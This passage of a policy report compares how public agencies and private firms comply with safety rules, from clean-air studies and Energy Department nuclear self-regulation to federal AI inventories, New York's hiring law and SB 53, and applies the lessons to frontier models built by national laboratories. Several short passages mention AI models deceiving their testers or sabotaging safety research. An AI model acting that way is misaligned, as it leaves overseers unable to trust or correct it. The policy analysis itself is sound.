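| Clean-air violator received any sanction | 1% less likely | Under 1 point | No |
| Clean-air violator received a fine | 20% less likely | About 5 points | Yes |
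| Drinking-water violator faced formal enforcement | Less likely | About 3 points | No |

The percentages in the second column are relative, and most of the absolute differences are small. If 11 of every 100 private plants broke clean-air rules in a year, about 12 of every 100 similar public plants did. The difference in fines is more serious. If regulators fined 25 of every 100 private violators, they fined only about 20 of every 100 public ones.

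The monitoring result probably reveals the most about management. A utility can commit a health violation because its river is dirty, but a monitoring violation usually means staff didn't take enough samples or report the results on time.

The clean-air gap was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility that reports to the federal government. They think this is because the facilities were too varied to compare well. Comparing a town incinerator with an aluminium smelter is harder than comparing two hospitals.

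### Why an agency might comply less

Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by comparing what it costs to obey a rule with what it costs to break it.

Obeying safety rules can be harder for a public agency than for a company. A company that needs new filters can often raise its prices to pay for them, especially if its competitors have to buy them too. A city water department has to persuade politicians to raise water rates, and the voters who pay those rates may object.

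An agency is also more likely than a company to escape the rule, because few companies could get Congress to exempt a project. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power utility, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, then got Congress to exempt the dam.

Finally, penalties have less force against public bodies. A fine on a city takes money from the same public the regulator is trying to protect. A regulator can threaten to close a private plant, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly shut down the US Navy. Regulators who expect to lose a political fight, or who sympathise with fellow public servants, also have less reason to punish an agency.

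This explanation is plausible, but the study measured violations and penalties, not the politics behind them. Other causes could produce the same gap. For example, the clean-air comparison did not adjust for the age of a plant's equipment, so public hospitals might have had older boilers.

Konisky warned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that privatisation can reduce accountability, so the study is not a case for selling public utilities. Konisky suggested giving public bodies more help and stronger incentives instead.

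### What happens after a regulator acts

Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied whether enforcement changes how public and private sites behave afterwards. The University of Kansas Institute for Policy & Social Research's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises their work. They used monthly records from September 1997 to January 2016 for large sites that discharge wastewater under the Clean Water Act in six states. The sample had 728 private sites and 1,787 government sites. Of the government sites, 1,346 were municipal sewage plants and 441 were other facilities, such as hospitals and power plants.

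Government sites committed fewer violations after enforcement actions against them, but Earnhart and Jacobson found no statistically significant effect at private sites. This suggests that the usual penalties were too weak to change companies' behaviour much, though it doesn't prove that enforcement has no effect on them.

Municipal sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private sites, and regulators took action against them more often. But the municipal plants were more diligent about reporting. Other government facilities broke discharge limits less often than private sites.

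### Can both studies be right?

Konisky and Teodoro mainly measured how often sites broke the rules, while Earnhart and Jacobson mainly measured how sites responded to enforcement. A public plant can do worse than a private one on the first measure and better on the second. Suppose a public plant breaks its limits 12 times a year and a private plant 10 times. After a regulator takes action against both, the public plant improves to 11 violations a year and the private plant stays at 10.

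The samples also differ. Municipal sewage plants make up three-quarters of the government sites in the Clean Water Act study, but Konisky and Teodoro's main comparison doesn't include them. A sewage plant has to treat whatever comes through the city's drains, including after a storm, while a factory has more control over its waste. Earnhart and Jacobson's results imply that some of the municipal violations were beyond managers' control, so it would be unfair to treat all of them as signs of careless management.

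Public water utilities had more monitoring violations than private ones, while municipal sewage plants reported more reliably than private sites. The results may differ because water and sewage laws require different paperwork, but neither study establishes this.

The studies also disagree about penalties. Konisky and Teodoro argue that penalties work less well on agencies than on companies, but they did not test whether public and private sites respond differently. Earnhart and Jacobson tested this and found the opposite. Their Clean Water Act study is better evidence on this point because it measured the response directly. Perhaps public managers care less about the money than about embarrassment or having to explain themselves to a mayor.

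### The April 2026 deadline for federal agencies

The White House memo M-25-21 gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply its minimum practices, such as testing and impact assessments, to high-impact AI or stop using it. For the article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The Department of Labor said it had met all the requirements and had paused or ended any use that fell short. Its inventory listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it filled in the nine compliance fields for each. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, which took them outside the requirements.

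Some agencies' inventories were less reassuring than their statements. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but according to its inventory, NASA was still developing monitoring and had not completed an independent review. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor published updated inventories. They may have done some of the work without publishing it, and a partial government shutdown had restricted Homeland Security for more than 50 days. But Homeland Security's agents use Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, so the public had good reason to want the department's inventory.

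Agencies also had plenty of warning. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, under the previous administration's memo.

### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

The Energy Department met part of the deadline by relabelling its two high-impact uses in operation as not high-impact, so the minimum practices no longer applied to them. It made the change in April to Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both used at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. EPA also relabelled a records management system as not high-impact, and its one remaining high-impact use in operation had not yet met all the requirements.

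The new labels may be right. Someone who uses Copilot to tidy an email isn't making a decision about anybody's rights. Copilot Studio is a harder case because staff can use it to build their own AI agents, and the risk depends on what they build. The Energy Department set up a working group in 2025 that wrote a checklist for labeling decisions, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). The department could have changed the labels after a careful second look, but it did not respond when FedScoop asked for comment.

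The department also lists a tool at Los Alamos that searches documents for lessons from past work. According to the inventory, the department's chief AI officer waived the requirement for an independent review of the tool and reported the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget. Yet the department labeled the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. Perhaps the department was applying the rules voluntarily, or perhaps someone filled in the form wrongly.

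The two cases suggest that the department applies the memo to its laboratories in practice, even though the memo's definition of an agency excludes most of them. They are also an early indication of how much a laboratory's duties could depend on a label that its own department chooses. Neither case involves a dangerous model or proves a breach.

### What government auditors found

Federal agencies were already behind on simpler AI rules. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that of 23 large civilian agencies, ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. Of the 20 agencies with AI uses to list, 15 had produced incomplete or inaccurate inventories. Two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

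GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, which had implemented four of them by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The White House is partly responsible, because at the time of GAO's first audit it had not yet issued guidance that agencies needed, and it has since replaced its main AI memo. An agency may be sensible to wait for the next version of the rules, but people affected by its AI get no protection in the meantime.

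Compliance with the reporting rules in M-25-21 was also slow at first. Agencies had to publish compliance plans by the end of September 2025. FedScoop found about 20, but for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies it could find neither a plan nor the AI strategy that was also due. A government shutdown began immediately after the deadline, and NASA and the Justice Department mentioned it in their replies to FedScoop.

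New York City's government has similar problems. In August 2026, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli reported that the city had only partly carried out the three recommendations from a 2023 audit. The city had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Risk assessments were voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. The city says it documented a record number of algorithmic tools in March.

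### Companies and New York's hiring law

The best evidence on companies also comes from New York City. Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. They must pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell job applicants about the tool. The law covers city agencies as well as private employers, according to *Null Compliance* (2024).

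For that study, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found bias audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some employers probably didn't use such a tool, and others may have sent notices by email. The law also applies only if the tool's score replaces human judgment, overrides it, or counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could buy the same software, and one could escape the law by saying its managers give more weight to the interview. Outsiders can't check this, so *Null Compliance* uses its title to name cases where nobody can tell whether an employer's silence is lawful.

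Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine for a single violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a published audit that revealed discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. Nearly all the published audits passed a common rule of thumb, which says the selection rate for the least-selected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish.

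New York City did little to check whether companies were obeying its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a state audit of the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, but state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

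These 32 companies had at least published something, so they were probably among the more compliant. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it accepted most of the recommendations but declined to look for violations before anyone complained. Because its complaint line loses most complaints, the department is unlikely to see much evidence of violations this way.

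### SB 53 and the EU code

Compliance with the frontier laws is even harder to measure, because each company writes many of its own rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they test models, and what they promise to do about a dangerous model. One company might promise to delete the model's weights, while another might promise only to pause development. A company with a strict framework could therefore break its promises and still be safer than a company that kept weaker ones.

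The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the model had reached that risk level but OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI relied on its own interpretation of the rule it had written and replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported.

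California has started to enforce laws other than SB 53 against OpenAI. In September, the Attorney General subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into its AI incidents, and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in November under unfair competition and public nuisance law, so even if it wins, the case may not settle whether OpenAI obeyed SB 53.

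There is less evidence from Europe. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). This test is stricter than SB 53's because the company doesn't choose all the criteria. But giving the AI Office a framework doesn't show outsiders whether the company follows it, and the European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026. OpenAI's report on the German wiki shows that at least one company has used the incident channel.

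### What this means for frontier developers

Federal agencies look bad on AI partly because they have to publish inventories that reporters can check. A private hospital that uses the same colonoscopy software as Veterans Affairs has no federal duty to list it, so nobody can count how many private hospitals would have missed the deadline. The AI evidence therefore doesn't show that companies obey safety rules better than public bodies do.

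Statistics also won't settle the question for frontier models any time soon. Reliably detecting a gap as small as the one in clean-air compliance, 11% against 12%, would take about 16,000 yearly records from each sector. Konisky and Teodoro had about 49,000 in total. Even if 20% of developers in one sector and 40% in the other broke the rules each year, detecting the difference would take about 80 records from each sector. At one record per developer per year, five public and five private developers would need 16 years to produce that many, and there are no public frontier developers yet.

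The reasons behind the environmental results are more useful than the percentages. Most of the public sites Konisky and Teodoro studied belonged to local governments, but federal sites showed the same pattern of violations. Their explanation would fit a national laboratory well. The laboratory would need public money for an expensive safeguard, and its department could ask the president or Congress for an exemption. Taxpayers might also end up paying any fine, although the Energy Department can already penalise the contractors that run its nuclear sites.

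The evidence on private companies applies less well to AI than the evidence on public bodies does. A power company rarely loses customers to a faster rival because it installed a filter, but an AI company could lose them by delaying a launch. Frontier companies may therefore have a stronger reason to skimp on safety than the utilities in these studies did.

The Clean Water Act study suggests that outside enforcement can work on public developers even when the penalty doesn't threaten their survival. It doesn't support letting agencies police themselves.

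Who decides whether a rule applies may matter more than who owns the model. Federal agencies decide whether an AI tool is the principal basis for a decision, New York employers decide how much weight a score carries, and OpenAI interpreted its own framework. In each case, the organisation with the most to lose if a duty applied had a large say in whether it did. A threshold based on the number of training operations leaves much less room for argument, but SB 53's test for reporting a deceptive model, a "materially higher" catastrophic risk, again depends on the developer's judgement.

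A regulator would also need more than a count of the incidents developers report. Municipal sewage plants broke more limits than private sites but were more reliable about reporting. If public AI laboratories were also more reliable about reporting, one that reported all ten of its incidents would look worse than a company that had twenty and reported two. Inspectors would have to check the developers' own test records to know which was safer.

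## What does nuclear safety at the national laboratories show about self-regulation?

The US Department of Energy and its predecessors have regulated nuclear safety at their own sites since 1946. This is the closest precedent for a government that checks the safety of powerful AI it builds. The department has caught and punished some careless contractors. But it has kept outside regulators away for decades, and in 2025 it relaxed its reactor rules without telling the public.

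A separate federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulates commercial reactors. Before 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up because the two jobs conflicted. The NRC took over commercial safety, while the Energy Department eventually inherited the weapons work and the research laboratories, and still has both jobs there.

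### How the department regulates itself

The Department of Energy (DOE) writes many of its safety requirements as internal "orders" and puts them into its contracts with the organisations that run the laboratories. Staff in its field offices watch the work and read the contractors' safety reports, and the contractors also assess themselves. GAO's *External Regulation Savings in Safety and Health Activities at DOE Science Laboratories* (2003) counted about 1,400 safety and health staff for the ten science laboratories, about 95% of whom worked for the contractors.

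A contract does little to protect safety if it gives safety little weight. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, radioactive tritium leaked from a fuel storage basin into an aquifer that supplied nearby residents with drinking water. Safety and health made up only 7.5% of the criteria the Department of Energy used to judge the contractor's performance in 1996, and the department had consistently rated the contractor's safety and health work as good or excellent. The department eventually ended the contract.

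In 1996 the department started fining contractors as well. Its enforcement office had four investigators at headquarters and relied mainly on contractors to report their own violations. It could fine them for breaking formal regulations, but not orders the department had never turned into regulations. By 1999 the department had issued regulations on only two of the eleven safety areas it had planned to cover, according to GAO's *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999).

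Field offices also disagreed about which sites the quality assurance regulation covered. Savannah River in South Carolina and Hanford in Washington State both had closed reactors that still contained radioactive material. Savannah River classified its reactors as nuclear facilities and Hanford did not, so the regulation applied only at Savannah River. The department's relabelling of Copilot at Oak Ridge in 2026 raised a similar problem.

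GAO still thought the enforcement office was useful. It was separate from the offices that ran the programmes, it checked that contractors had fixed problems, and it published its findings.

The department's defence sites also get some outside scrutiny from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988. The board can make recommendations but can't force the department to follow them. Its recommendations can still have an effect. In the 1990s, for example, the board proposed combining the department's scattered safety requirements into one management system, and the department began to do so.

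### The fines that nonprofits didn't pay

From 1996 to 1998 the department took 33 enforcement actions and assessed about $1.8 million in penalties, an average of roughly $55,000 each. About a third of the total, roughly $605,000, went unpaid because certain nonprofit operators were exempt.

The University of California ran Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the Department of Energy. The department assessed $313,125 in penalties against the university for exposing workers to too much radiation and for repeatedly breaking procedures meant to prevent an uncontrolled nuclear reaction. The university paid none of it, and in fiscal 1998 it received 96% of the $6.4 million performance fee available under its contract.

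Congress had a reasonable motive for the exemption. When it authorised the fines in 1988, laboratory operators were generally reimbursed for their costs but earned no fee, so a university would have had to pay a fine from its own money. Legislators worried that universities would stop running laboratories, so they exempted seven named contractors. In 1993 the department extended the exemption to all nonprofit educational institutions.

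By 1999 nearly all the operators could earn a fee, but the department wanted to extend the exemption to every nonprofit contractor. It argued that contracts were a better way to hold nonprofits accountable. The Livermore fee makes that hard to believe. GAO's *Views on Proposed Legislation on Civil Penalties for Nuclear Safety Violations* (2001) supported ending the exemption because the main reason for it had disappeared.

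Congress ended nonprofits' exemption from fines for contracts signed from 8 August 2005. The regulation published by FindLaw now caps a nonprofit's fines each year at the total fees it receives from the department that year. At Livermore in 1998, that cap would have been about $6.1 million, nearly twenty times the penalties. The cap protects a university's other assets but still allows a fine large enough for its managers to notice.

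### The attempt to bring in outside regulators

In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that her department would seek outside regulation of worker safety. Two years later an advisory committee concluded that the department had used secrecy to deflect public scrutiny, and that contamination at its sites was "clear evidence" that self-regulation had failed. The contamination was weaker evidence than the committee suggested, because much of it came from weapons production early in the Cold War, when standards were lower everywhere. But the department accepted the broader case for change and in 1996 set a ten-year timetable for ending self-regulation.

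The next secretary, Federico Peña, decided to test the idea first. From October 1997 to January 1999 the NRC simulated regulation at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge and a fuel storage basin at Savannah River, comparing each with the safety standards it considered appropriate. NRC (1999) reported that its oversight would require few, if any, changes to the facilities or their safety programmes. It could have licensed Berkeley and the Oak Ridge centre immediately.

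The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, also took part at Berkeley and Oak Ridge. At Oak Ridge it found 75 violations and classified 54 as serious. It calculated simulated fines of $75,000 at Oak Ridge and $58,000 at Berkeley. OSHA thought similar commercial sites would have about as many problems.

In February 1999 a third secretary, Bill Richardson, decided to keep self-regulation, arguing that the likely costs of external regulation outweighed the benefits. The department estimated a one-off cost of $7 million to $23 million for the three pilot sites, but warned that Berkeley alone might cost another $75 million.

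GAO's Gary Jones challenged that figure in his testimony to Congress, *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (Jones, 1999). He explained that the $75 million was for cleaning up two old particle accelerators, which the laboratory had always planned to do. The estimate came from a 1992 report, and the laboratory's latest figures were about half as high. The NRC had also said it would probably let the laboratory do the work on a cheaper schedule. The department had similarly counted $4 million for radiation alarms at Oak Ridge that the NRC would probably not have required.

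Congress tried again in 2001, when it told the department to plan a move to outside regulation at its ten science laboratories. The department replied that it was "neutral" and needed another study. But directors of laboratories with nearly 90% of the ten-laboratory budget told GAO they supported outside regulation if they held the licences and the department cut back its own oversight (GAO, *Observations on Using External Agencies to Regulate Nuclear and Worker Safety*, 2002).

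GAO's estimates the following year ranged from $41 million in annual savings to $5 million in extra costs, depending on how much oversight the department kept. The $41 million is doubtful because it relied on a comparison with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which handles little radioactive material and has no accelerator. The department reasonably objected that the hazards were different. But even the most expensive case looks affordable. Adding about $7 million a year for new NRC and OSHA staff brings it to about $12 million, or 0.3% of the $4.4 billion budget for the laboratories and their overseers. One-off upgrades would have cost more, though nobody had a reliable figure.

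The department's better argument was that, for national security, an outside regulator could delay urgent defence work and wouldn't be required by its mandate to give that work as much weight as the department did. Even the science laboratories do some defence work, such as studying how radiation from a "dirty bomb" would spread. But the United Kingdom and France use outside regulators for parts of their nuclear defence research, and officials there told GAO they didn't share this concern. The UK moved much of the oversight of two nuclear defence research sites to outside regulators within two years.

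GAO concluded that the main obstacle was "philosophical opposition", not a lack of data. That seems right, given how often the department asked for another study after the pilots had answered the main question. Congress could have required the change by law but never did.

### The rewritten reactor orders

In May 2025 President Trump told the Department of Energy to approve at least three experimental reactors. Each was meant to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Research reactors usually take at least two years to build once construction starts.

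The department chose projects from ten companies. It offered them faster approval, through the department instead of the NRC, but no money. The department had mostly regulated a few reactors on government property until then, but now it would also approve privately developed reactors, some of them outside the national laboratories.

Officials rewrote the safety orders for these reactors and gave the new versions to the companies. The public learned of this only in January 2026, when the NPR journalist Geoff Brumfiel published *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*. The article reported that the department had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the originals.

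| Subject | Earlier orders | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' radiation doses | Keep them as far below the legal limit as reasonably achievable | No such requirement |
| Critical safety systems | A designated engineer for each | No such requirement |
| Radioactive discharges into sewers the government doesn't own | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Protecting water supplies from discharges | Use the best available technology | No such requirement |
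| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages in total | One order of 23 pages |

A shorter rulebook isn't necessarily less safe. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, thinks the rule on minimising doses is worth reconsidering because people have sometimes applied it too strictly. But Huff also called the changes "very clearly a loosening" and wanted a public discussion of them. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists worries most about security, because several of the designs use more highly enriched uranium, which thieves might want.

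The cuts might not help the companies much. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chair whom Trump fired in 2025, pointed out that detailed rules tell contractors how to comply. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, said that a company that followed the looser order on sewers could still break the Clean Water Act.

The department published the orders in February, after NPR requested them under freedom-of-information law. It said it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety and security. Those copies had "Approved" on their covers, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). The department's answer might have been a good one if they had been drafts, since regulators often consult companies while drafting rules. People living near the planned reactors had as much reason as the companies to read the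 orders.

The secrecy was possible because the department can change an order internally, without the public notice and comment that a formal regulation requires. The same month Brumfiel's story appeared, the department wanted to drop some worker safety standards on welding and respirators, and it had to publish the proposal because those standards were in regulations.

The department also gave each company a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application. The teams report directly to the energy secretary, who had a presidential deadline to meet. A safety reviewer who wanted another month to check a cooling system could therefore face pressure from them.

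The department beat its target. Four test reactors reached criticality by 4 July, one in Utah and three at Idaho National Laboratory, according to the Department of Energy's *The Golden Era of American Nuclear Energy Has Arrived* (2026). This shows that the faster route gets reactors started, but it shows little about safety, since at least two of the tests were at "zero power", meaning the reactor produced almost no heat. Many of the rules the department cut, such as those on waste and guards, also matter more when a reactor runs for years.

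### Using the department's approval to get a commercial licence

A company with the department's approval still needs an NRC licence to sell electricity commercially. By law, the department can authorise only reactors built under contract with it and on its behalf, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026).

In April 2026 the NRC proposed a rule to connect the two systems, and it adopted the final version on 22 October. A company can now cite an approval from the Energy Department or the Department of War as evidence that its design is safe. It must explain how that approval satisfies the NRC's requirements and address any relevant differences. For example, if it tested a reactor in the Utah desert and wanted to build a commercial one beside a river, it would have to address the risk of flooding.

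Some of this is sensible, because repeating a good test wastes time and real operating data can be better evidence than a calculation. The NRC says it will still evaluate each commercial project independently and that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

The second review could miss a mistake made in the first. The executive order behind the rule says the NRC should focus solely on new risks and not revisit those that either department has already addressed. In its April proposal, the NRC (2026) expected that it would not need to repeat earlier technical reviews. If the Energy Department had overlooked a weak valve, the NRC might not check it.

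Thirteen campaign groups, including Beyond Nuclear (2026), made a broader version of this objection in May. They argued that the NRC was giving up its legal duty to protect the public and relying on findings with a "promotional bias". Beyond Nuclear wants to phase out nuclear power, so it would probably oppose any rule that made licensing faster. But its point about bias is good, because the NRC would be relying on reviews by a department that had been racing to meet a deadline.

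The NRC can see some of that work as it happens. In January, about a dozen of its experts were on loan to the Energy Department for its reviews. NRC guidance also lets staff observe the departments' reviews, ask questions and give their views, according to *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026). The NRC could catch mistakes early this way, but it could also end up judging conclusions that its own staff helped reach.

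The NRC is also less independent than it used to be. Besides firing Hanson, Trump ordered it to finish approvals of new reactor designs within 18 months, which led to criticism that he was weakening the agency (Reuters, *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects*, 2026). Moving safety decisions to another agency doesn't achieve much if the president can set that agency's deadlines and dismiss its leaders.

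### How well does the comparison fit AI?

The conflict of interest would be much the same. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, so if a laboratory trained a frontier model for the mission, the department would be checking the safety of something it had promised to deliver.

Secrecy would probably be a bigger problem with AI. Anyone with the right equipment can test drinking water for tritium, whatever the laboratory says. But if a model deceived its testers, the only evidence might be in the laboratory's own records, which officials could classify.

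Private companies could also avoid stricter AI rules by working with the government. The reactor companies got the department's lighter review by building under contract with it. An AI company might use SB 53's exception for federal contracts to avoid some of California's transparency duties. The United States has no commercial licence for AI models, so a company could not yet use the department's approval to help get one. If Congress created such a licence, companies would have an obvious reason to ask for the same shortcut as the reactor companies.

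The nuclear comparison is weaker on technical standards. Engineers can calculate how much uranium will sustain a chain reaction and how much concrete will stop the radiation. The NRC's pilots went smoothly partly because both agencies already knew roughly what made a facility safe. No comparable calculation shows whether a new AI model will deceive its developer, and experts disagree about which tests would reveal deception. An outside AI regulator would have to develop standards while enforcing them, so the 1990s cost estimates are no guide to its costs.

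It would be better for an outside regulator to make the decision, even though the laboratory's scientists would know the model best. A vague standard leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it, and someone under pressure to launch is a poor choice for that role. The scientists could supply the evidence and explain it to the regulator.

Reactors also stay in one place. The NRC's plan for regulating Oak Ridge included an inspector who would be based there. A laboratory could copy an AI model to five other sites in a day, and an inspector at the first site would see only one of the six places where it could cause harm. An AI regulator would need to track every copy.

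## How would each regime treat a frontier model built by a national laboratory?

A national laboratory that built a frontier model might have few duties under existing AI law. California's and New York's laws could apply to the contractor that runs the laboratory, but the contractor might be able to avoid them in several ways. The federal rules mostly apply once an agency uses a model to make decisions. The EU AI Act is the most likely to apply, but only if the laboratory offered the model in Europe.

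No national laboratory has announced a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a plan to train one. But the US Department of Energy's laboratories are building many smaller models and have enough computing power to train larger ones.

### What the Genesis Mission is building

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy leads it and has organised staff from its 17 laboratories into five teams, covering data, infrastructure, models, national challenges and partnerships. Its partner companies include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October. Nvidia promised $1 billion of this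 and OpenAI $200 million.

Most of the science is specialised. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. One will design microchips that survive extreme cold and radiation, and another will run particle accelerators. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes a planned model for cleaning up nuclear waste, to be trained on more than 30 years of data from the department's plants. A model that predicts how radioactive sludge behaves couldn't plan a cyberattack, so there is no reason for the frontier laws to cover it, even though the department calls its technology "Super Intelligence".

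The mission also uses general-purpose models, which mostly come from companies. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the laboratories tune frontier models for their own work and build AI agents on models from US industry. The start-up Reflection AI will supply models to the laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

Tuning a company's model probably wouldn't make a laboratory a frontier developer in California. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. If a company had trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations, a laboratory could use almost 10^26 more to modify it before reaching that threshold.

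The models team's public commitment on safety is short. The Department of Energy promises open tools and benchmarks to test each model's "robustness, generalizability, scientific validity, and safety". The commitment doesn't list dangerous capabilities, set a level of risk at which work would stop, or include outside testing. These omissions are reasonable in a two-page leaflet, but SB 53 would require a large company to publish much more.

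The project behind the leaflet includes some safety work. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* shows separate teams for model evaluation and for safety and security. It also shows an "AI Self Improvement" team, whose name could mean anything from models that learn from new experiments to AI that designs better AI. In the second case, the team would be doing some of the research that most worries people about frontier companies.

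### Genesis-Science-1

Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research, is the closest thing to a general-purpose laboratory model. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes it as a "trillion-parameter-class" language model that the company planned to release by the end of the year.

Although the model carries the mission's name, a private company, Arcee AI, is doing most of the work. According to *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee will find the computing power, train the model and release it. The laboratories will supply data, design tests and check the results. In California, Arcee would therefore be the developer if the model crossed the threshold. If Arcee's revenue was below $500 million, it would have to provide a basic transparency report and incident reports, but not a safety plan. The laboratories would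 probably have no duties.

The model is unlikely to cross the threshold, despite its size. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them much cheaper to train. For example, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, and 18 trillion tokens of training data. Its training takes roughly

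6 × (2.3 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations,

or a fortieth of the Californian threshold. Arcee hasn't published an equivalent figure for Genesis-Science-1. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 830 billion active parameters to reach 10^26, which is nearly all of them.

The safeguards planned for Genesis-Science-1 mostly protect the Department of Energy's own computers. *About Genesis-Science-1* says the model will run approved tools in isolated environments, keep a record of each run and never get blanket access to the department's systems. People will approve decisions about safety, security and publication. These precautions are sensible, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without any of them. The department acknowledges that each institution using the model will have to design and enforce its own controls.

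### Could a laboratory reach 10^26 operations?

The Department of Energy's *About the Genesis Mission* puts the total speed of the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaflops, or 4 × 10^21 operations a second, at low precision. Low-precision arithmetic uses shorter numbers, so chips can do more of it. Suppose training needs longer numbers that halve the speed, and that the chips achieve 30% of their theoretical maximum because they spend time waiting for data. The machines could then manage

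4 × 10^21 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6 × 10^20 operations a second,

and 10^26 operations would take about 167,000 seconds, or 46 hours.

No laboratory could do it that fast. The machines are at several sites, and splitting one training run between them would slow it down. The total may include machines the department has announced but not finished. It may also be based on the most flattering measure of speed. Chip makers often quote the speed for 4-bit calculations with a shortcut that skips zeros, which on Nvidia's Blackwell chips is about eight times the speed for ordinary 16-bit training. If the department counted this way, the run would take nearly eight days.

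Aurora, the exascale computer at Argonne National Laboratory, reached 11.6 × 10^18 operations a second in a 2024 benchmark that mixes high and low precision. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 100 days. Training a model is less efficient than running a benchmark, so 200 days might be more realistic, and other scientists would be unable to use Aurora for most of that time.

A laboratory could also rent computers. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and achieves 30% of its maximum speed, 10^26 operations would cost roughly $185 million. That is less than 8% of what companies promised the Genesis Mission in October, though much of their contribution is software and they expect many projects to share it.

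Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle. A laboratory would also need people who know how to train such a model, most of whom can earn far more at a company, and a department willing to put one project ahead of hundreds of others. A model trained with 10^26 operations might not be as good as the best commercial ones, because the leading companies probably use several times as many. But it would count as a frontier model under the state laws if those laws covered its owner.

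### One model, five owners

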